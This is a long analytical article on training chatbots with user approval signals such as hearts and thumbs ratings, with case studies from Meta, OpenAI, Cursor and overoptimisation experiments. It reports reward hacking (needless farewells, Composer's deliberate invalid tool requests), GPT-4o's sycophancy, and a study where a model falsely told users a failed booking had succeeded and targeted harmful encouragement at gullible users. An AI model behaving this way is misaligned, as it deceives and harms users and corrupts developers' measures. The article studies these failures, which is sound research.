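| Heart weight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

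Han and colleagues gave each reward its own prompts. The helpfulness reward scored answers to instruction and reasoning tasks, the safety reward scored answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and P[Love] scored answers to prompts from live traffic. The weights set how strongly each task influenced the shared model, rather than combining three scores for the same answer. On this description, the helpfulness reward didn't directly penalize an unhelpful answer to a P[Love] prompt, because it scored only answers to other prompts.

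### Results of the live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The aggressive version raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages, or about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages. About 99.9% of messages got no heart, and the test recorded nothing else about how people felt about them.

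The 95% confidence interval is 187 to 374 extra hearts per million for the aggressive version and 7 to 187 for the moderate version. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one user may send dozens. If correlation between prompts from the same user raised the true variance by more than about 17%, the moderate gain would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as large.

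Han and colleagues report that the average helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. The differences in score are more informative than these percentages, because a reward trained on comparisons has no natural zero. If these are raw Bradley–Terry rewards and the gap was the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56%. That would make the aggressive version noticeably but not drastically worse by the annotators' standard.

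The study's own argument makes this loss harder to judge. If annotators don't share users' priorities, a lower score from a model of annotators' preferences could partly reflect a difference in taste. Meta could have asked users which version helped them more, or checked whether they came back. Han and colleagues report neither for this test, although they had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to retention.

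The rate of safety violations also rose, by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, which is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Users seldom react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request, so P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little effect, and then relied on the safety reward to offset the bias. The higher violation rates suggest that the reward didn't fully offset it. *WildReward* found the same problem in users' written feedback, where some people complained after a model rightly refused a sensitive request.

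### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In the training data, chatbot messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often leave a heart as they finish a chat, when the chatbot's last message is often a farewell, so these hearts probably reflected satisfaction with the chat more than with the farewell itself.

Training could change only what the chatbot wrote, not whether a user was satisfied or ready to leave. But it could add farewells, which P[Love] had learned to associate with hearts. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the aggressive version. This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

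In one conversation a user repeatedly typed gibberish, and the aggressive version wished him well and said goodbye each time. It said goodbye most often when a prompt was unclear, perhaps because it had no useful answer that could score higher than a goodbye.

The farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. The aggressive version wrote about 20,800 more "bye" messages per million than the baseline. If each was still twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have added about 21 of the 280 extra hearts.

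Most of the gain probably came from tone. The heart-trained versions used more cheerful language and more exclamation marks, and a separate sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. Average response length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues classify the farewells as reward hacking and the warmer tone as a response to what users like. They may be right, but the reward doesn't measure that difference. If users reward cheerfulness even when they need something else, the warmer tone is also partly reward hacking.

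Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user in a sample exchange said the day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on the user's mind. A higher-scoring reply left out the question and offered a list of resources. A closing question may be the most useful part of a reply to someone who wants to talk, although many are padding that users may not miss.

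Han and colleagues list the moderate version as free of visible reward hacking because it didn't repeat its farewells over and over, but that is only the most obvious symptom. It still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline and had lost just as many follow-up questions.

### Approval and benefit

Later evidence from another chatbot shows that users can approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged those with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential". These conversations could leave users with false beliefs, or involved users handing moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

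Some conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was still above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's judgement against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. This may be because users can mark down a harm only if they notice it before they rate the conversation, and people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it's false.

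The evidence covers only people who chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Some users may also sincerely want to be told what to do.

Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on a conventional preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers and kept the 360 most likely to get them. Claude then produced up to 32 answers to each, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Unlike the users' ratings, the preference model didn't favour disempowering answers, but it didn't reliably screen them out either.

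### Tuning the weight and adding a constraint

Han and colleagues controlled the farewells by training with several heart weights and comparing the results. This practical method led them to prefer the moderate version, but it catches only the faults that someone thinks to look for. A team that counted repeated farewells but not follow-up questions would have seen little wrong with a weight of 0.1.

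They also suggest, but didn't test, optimising for hearts only among answers with a high helpfulness score. An invented example shows how this differs from a weighted sum. Suppose a useful answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, and a needless farewell scores 0.7 and 1.0. With a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and a heart weight of 0.1, the useful answer wins 0.72 to 0.59. If the heart weight rises to 0.3, the farewell wins 0.79 to 0.76. If the system first rejects every answer below 0.9 for helpfulness, the farewell loses at any heart weight.

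The constraint would probably stop needless farewells, which annotators would mark down. It would be less effective against a warm, well-written answer with a factual error that the helpfulness reward misses. It also lets annotators' judgments override users' reactions, which is in tension with the argument that annotators don't represent users. A company could reduce that tension by setting the helpfulness threshold low, so that annotators' judgments rule out bad answers and users' reactions determine the choice among acceptable ones.

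### Other products trained on user signals

Another Meta team was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would keep chatting. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used only the thumbs-up and keep-chatting predictions to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

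Their reasons match much of what happened with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the signal encouraged the kind of flattery OpenAI had seen in ChatGPT. They often left an early clarifying question unrated and rewarded the final answer, which taught the predictor to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a predictor could do well by recognising the type without judging the answer. The predictor also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

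The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two answers. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased users' engagement in week-long A/B tests. This weakens the claim that annotators can't stand in for users, at least when the question they answer is close to what the company wants from users. But Nie and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two kinds of reward, and engaging users is a different goal from benefiting them.

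Annotators' preferences didn't prevent over-optimisation either. On prompts from live traffic, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a higher rate than for any successful release. In the live test, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Afterwards, the team treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, combined many signals. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict behaviours such as reporting an insight, complaining, leaving early and returning days later. They then gave 26 of these predictions hand-chosen weights and added them up.

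In simulated conversations, choosing answers only by how likely the user was to agree produced 95% of the combined reward's gain in predicted retention. But the simulated users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about their problems. A team tracking only retention would have seen almost no difference between the two rewards.

Zhu and colleagues then tested a chatbot trained on the combined reward for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.60 points. The researchers didn't measure whether users' symptoms improved. They had also rejected a set of weights with higher predicted retention because it made users write less, so the company used its own judgement to decide how much the users' behaviour should count.

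Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer on signals closer to the result users want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) describes updating the model from users' responses as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

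Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask needless clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked fewer questions, since a question seldom earned a heart. Cursor corrected both of Composer's faults by changing how it calculated the reward.

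Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks easier to catch, because users who are trying to get work done won't put up with them. That is plausible for code, which fails visibly when it is wrong. But a needless goodbye barely inconveniences a chatbot's user, and in Meta's test the version that said goodbye most often also received the most hearts.

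## OpenAI's GPT-4o update and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released it to all users, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

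### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two published accounts. Complaints about excessive praise followed almost at once. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

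VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of more worrying answers, in which the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's staff changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

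The restored version had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show how much of the harm came from sycophancy, and the withdrawn update was available too briefly to explain most of them.

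### How the new reward changed the balance

OpenAI trains each update by first fine-tuning a base model on good answers written by people or existing models, then using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

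The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but the combination might have contributed to sycophancy. The company believed the combination had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

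OpenAI tests many small changes separately before combining them, but the combination can behave differently from any single change. Suppose the existing rewards score a candid answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.15 in favour of the flattering answer. The candid answer still scores 0.25 higher after any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher after all three.

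Policy optimisation can turn that small reversal into a large change in behaviour. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and the KL penalty strength (τ) is 0.02, the ideal trained model would write the candid answer 148 times as often as the flattering one after two changes. After the third, it would write the flattering answer 12 times as often as the candid one. Testing each change alone, or even each pair, would not have revealed the problem.

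OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded more bluntly that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI hasn't published the reward weights or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, so it's unknown how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

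The new reward can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic. Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had already used other user signals. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that user feedback helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. In further passages, which the blogger ziyunli quotes in a post with the same title, they report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices.

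Prerelease versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Users liked the model so much that engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If users prefer flattery, they will tend to choose the more flattering of two answers.

### The launch decision

OpenAI's checks before the launch gave conflicting results.

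| Check | Basis for judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, choices between answers and usage by a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing | The judgement of experienced model designers | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy | No test in the launch process | None |

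Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new version was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. OpenAI launched it because users responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

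It isn't clear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, some staff had already identified the problem by name.

Besides their expertise, the testers knew that the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, while users only had to decide whether they liked an answer. The testers also spent a long time with each model and could see it praise good and bad ideas alike, but a user who rated one answer saw only the praise for her own idea. Users might also have noticed the sycophancy if OpenAI had asked them the testers' question and shown them enough examples.

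Blocking every popular update because a few testers feel uneasy would be impractical, since their unease may reflect only their own taste. OpenAI needed a sycophancy test to find out whether the testers were right, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

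### Why the A/B test missed the problem

An A/B test can show that a new version causes users to give higher ratings, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable. But higher ratings don't necessarily mean the new version is better. If people in both groups tend to approve of flattery, they will rate the more flattering version higher.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the candid answers they rate and 65% of the flattering ones. With 1,000 independent ratings in each group, the flattering answers would lead by about 2.3 standard errors, and with 100,000 in each group, by about 23. A larger test would make OpenAI more certain that users preferred the flattering answers, but it would not show whether those answers served them better.

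Rewarding a model for thumbs-up ratings trains it to produce whatever users approve of, and a test that also measures approval will then show the result as an improvement. OpenAI's A/B test also recorded usage, which could have revealed a problem if flattery had driven people away. But users in the trial came back more often, so both measures improved.

The public reacted differently from the users in the trial, perhaps because someone who reads a dozen examples online can see that ChatGPT praises everyone, while a user rating an answer judges only one reply to her own message. The people who complained may also have been unlike the trial users. OpenAI's accounts don't distinguish between these explanations.

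### Experiments on the appeal of agreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how people respond when a chatbot takes their side. They first measured how often 11 language models endorsed users' actions. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that every one of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

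The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human reply said visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable and said it was unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins. The study also included models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, so OpenAI's thumbs reward can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

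Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. One of these also varied how warm and human-like the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

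The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return with a similar question | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
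| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants also reported 6–9% more trust in the sycophantic model in the live chat and in the experiment that varied tone. But in an exploratory analysis of messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, only 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic ones.

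The preference for sycophantic replies was modest. In the live chat, the confidence interval for quality implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the groups were equal in size and ratings were roughly normal, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than one from the other group about 59% of the time. A developer could learn little from one rating, but a reward model trained on millions of ratings could pick up the pattern.

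A friendlier, more human-like tone alone didn't significantly change participants' ratings of quality, their wish to return or their judgement of the dispute. People were responding mainly to having their actions endorsed, so making a chatbot sound less enthusiastic may not solve the problem.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that validation is attractive because people like to think of themselves as good and honourable. Earlier research found that people consider algorithms fairer when the outcome favours them. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest".

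The experiments are limited as evidence about thumbs ratings. They measured responses after one exchange, and participants only said whether they would return. They also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, because people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from disliking criticism rather than liking praise.

### What thumbs-down ratings can reveal

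OpenAI defended its use of the data by saying that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong". Someone who asked about Paris, Texas, for example, knows that an answer about the French capital is useless. OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, during the weekend after the launch, before it decided to withdraw the update.

Like hearts, thumbs ratings miss errors that users don't notice. They may also penalise sound advice. For example, a person told that she owes her sister an apology might press thumbs-down for that reason alone.

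A developer could use these ratings to find possible failures without assuming that each rating is correct. Trained reviewers could read a sample of badly rated conversations and decide whether each answer was wrong or merely unwelcome. They would also need to read some highly rated conversations, because people would rarely give a bad rating to flattery that pleased them.

### What OpenAI promised and what it changed

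OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early and explain even small changes publicly. It promised, in its first account, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among personalities, but it did not promise to stop training on user ratings.

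The clearest change in training came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used the score as a reward. In offline tests, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

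These figures measure sycophancy directly, which approval ratings couldn't do. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the system that scored answers during training was independent of the one used in the tests. If both missed the same subtle forms of flattery, GPT-5 could learn them and still score well. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the immediate improvement but similarly warns that punishing obvious sycophancy may make sycophancy harder to detect, as happens with people.

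Many users missed GPT-4o and found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI brought the old model back for several months before retiring it in February 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took account of users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could also choose a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's enthusiasm. If warmth and agreement are as separate as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest, OpenAI could offer a warm chatbot without restoring GPT-4o's tendency to agree with users.

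The company remained under pressure to attract users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Schechner and colleagues reported that Altman had asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals included one-click feedback but not professional evaluations. The reporters write that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the engagement it produced. One person who had worked on GPT-4o called the increase in daily users a "wow" bump. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5's router, which chooses a model for each request, on users' preferences, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

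OpenAI added other checks while it continued to use these signals. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which hadn't been part of the launch process in April. OpenAI also said that after it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, responses in sensitive conversations fell short of its standards 65–80% less often. In March 2026, it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "you'll never believe", which could encourage people to keep chatting.

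Paid raters also check ChatGPT's answers for flattery. Báo Gia Lai's *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT*, a Vietnamese article based on reporting by the technology site 404 Media, says that hundreds of people score the answers from 1 to 7. They are told to look for excessive praise, mechanical writing and claims to human feelings. One rater said the guidelines changed often and were sometimes hard to reconcile.

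### Tests of newer models

Independent researchers have also found improvements, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026. Researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. These studies are better evidence of progress than OpenAI's figures alone, but they focus on serious risks rather than the everyday flattery that made the April update notorious.

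Everyday flattery is harder to assess from a few examples. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then started a new conversation and said it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with only part of the first claim but answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. She saw a small shift towards whichever opinion she stated. Both answers could also be honest if the evidence supports the second claim better, so a fair test would need many pairs of opposing opinions and an independent judgement of which side the evidence favours.

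## Experiments on optimising a flawed signal too hard

A live chatbot such as ChatGPT has no independent measure of whether an answer served the user. Researchers can get around this by setting up an experiment where they know the target, training a model on a flawed signal, and tracking the model's score on both. Three experiments from 2022 to 2024 did this. In one, the flaw came from the reward model that imitates the judge; in another, from users who approve of harmful answers; and in the third, from paid raters who had little time to check what they read.

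### A large reward model as the true judge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined its score as the target. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

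This design favours the proxy because every label comes from the true judge, who makes no mistakes and answers exactly the right question. If optimising against the proxy still produces the wrong outputs, the cause must be something the proxy failed to learn from those perfect labels.

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they used the KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm. This gives about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

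Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true reward followed

- R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n selection
- R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Rewards are measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores, with the starting model's average set to 0. The constant a describes the early gains from optimising, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce those gains. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

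The table works through the best-of-n formula with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, it is hard to over-optimise badly using best-of-n selection. The true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = a/(2b) = 2.5, and choosing among 16 answers achieves 79% of that peak. Choosing among 60,000 wastes a great deal of computing, but the true reward is still only 7% below the peak. It returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers to one question, more than anyone will ever generate.

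Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each step starts from wherever the last one ended. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted true reward against the proxy's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

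The proxy's score rose throughout, roughly in proportion to d. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would have slowed the rise in true reward but not reversed it, so the researchers attribute the reversal mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The gold model had labelled ordinary answers, and optimisation produced answers unlike any of them. The problem was therefore which items the judge had seen, one of the three ways in which likes and expert rankings differ.

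### Stopping early and improving the reward model

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising past that point, so to find it a developer needs occasional measurements from something closer to the target, such as a small batch of careful expert ratings. These measurements needn't be precise. In the invented best-of-n example, stopping anywhere between d = 1.5 and d = 3.5 gives at least 84% of the maximum gain.

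A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It raised the proxy's score at a given distance from the starting model, but not the true reward. The researchers warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

Larger reward models helped more. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly, which the researchers interpreted as growing robustness to unfamiliar answers. In the example, cutting b from 0.2 to 0.15 would lift the true reward at n = 1,400 from 1.25 to 1.56, and the peak would rise to 1.67 and move to around 180,000 answers. When the language model that wrote the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the true reward started higher and gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same distance.

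More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the models substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward can't exceed

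σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms in the brackets is smaller sets the limit. If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the second term is 7.6, so allowing a divergence much above 7.6 can't raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only about 0.7 to the useful divergence.

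For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in measured peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. If peak reward were simply proportional to √log M, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%.

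This matters for likes because their great advantage is that they are plentiful. Even when labels come directly from the true judge, the hundred-millionth adds almost nothing. Aouad and colleagues also tested unreliable labels by randomly reversing a third of them, and peak reward grew in much the same way. That is reassuring about careless clicks, but the experiment didn't include errors that users share, such as a taste for flattery. It also didn't use human preferences or train a language model. The researchers only chose or reweighted answers that an existing model had written.

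If unfamiliar answers cause the trouble, fresh labels on those answers should help. The OpenAI researchers applied their formula to training split into k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward becomes d(a − b log d + b log k). Three rounds add about 1.1bd to the reward, and nine add 2.2bd. The researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested repeated rounds in a simulation with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original language model each time was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

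Over-optimisation also occurs when developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve describes this kind of training too, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that a reward model with stronger reasoning isn't necessarily harder to exploit.

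In all these simulations, the gold model is itself only a model of human preferences, and the proxies are closely related to it, so both may miss things that a human judge would notice. The OpenAI researchers consider the main omission in their experiment to be the gap between a judge's labels and what people really want. The experiment measures the damage done by imperfectly imitating a perfect judge. With likes or hurried raters, the judge's own errors would add to that damage.

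### Simulated users who approve of harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a feedback signal whose flaw came from the users. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and politics. The model had already gone through safety training and initially behaved well in almost all of these conversations.

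When every simulated user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see that. They gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful plans that users were keen on.

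Real users usually vary more than this, so the researchers reran the conversations about personal problems with a mix of simulated users. Most rewarded sound advice, and as few as 2% rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give harmful answers to that 2% and appropriate answers to nearly everyone else.

The model could do this because the conversations contained clues about the user. The background descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. The result also held when the researchers used other differences between the two groups, so any clue that correlates with how a user rates will work.

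The 98% of users who rate sensibly offer little protection, because the model can tell them apart from the 2% who approve of harmful answers. The majority's thumbs-down ratings discourage harmful answers only in conversations like their own. If the model couldn't tell the groups apart, the majority's ratings would outweigh the minority's.

User ratings and expert rankings differ in how much information the model has about the judge, however good the judges are. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will compare its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot has access to what its user has just written, and a memory feature may give it much more. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators lose the protection of being unknown to the model when they hold the conversations themselves, because they then reveal something about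 who they are.

Targeted harm is also hard to find. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from that group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when the model was trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of the users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

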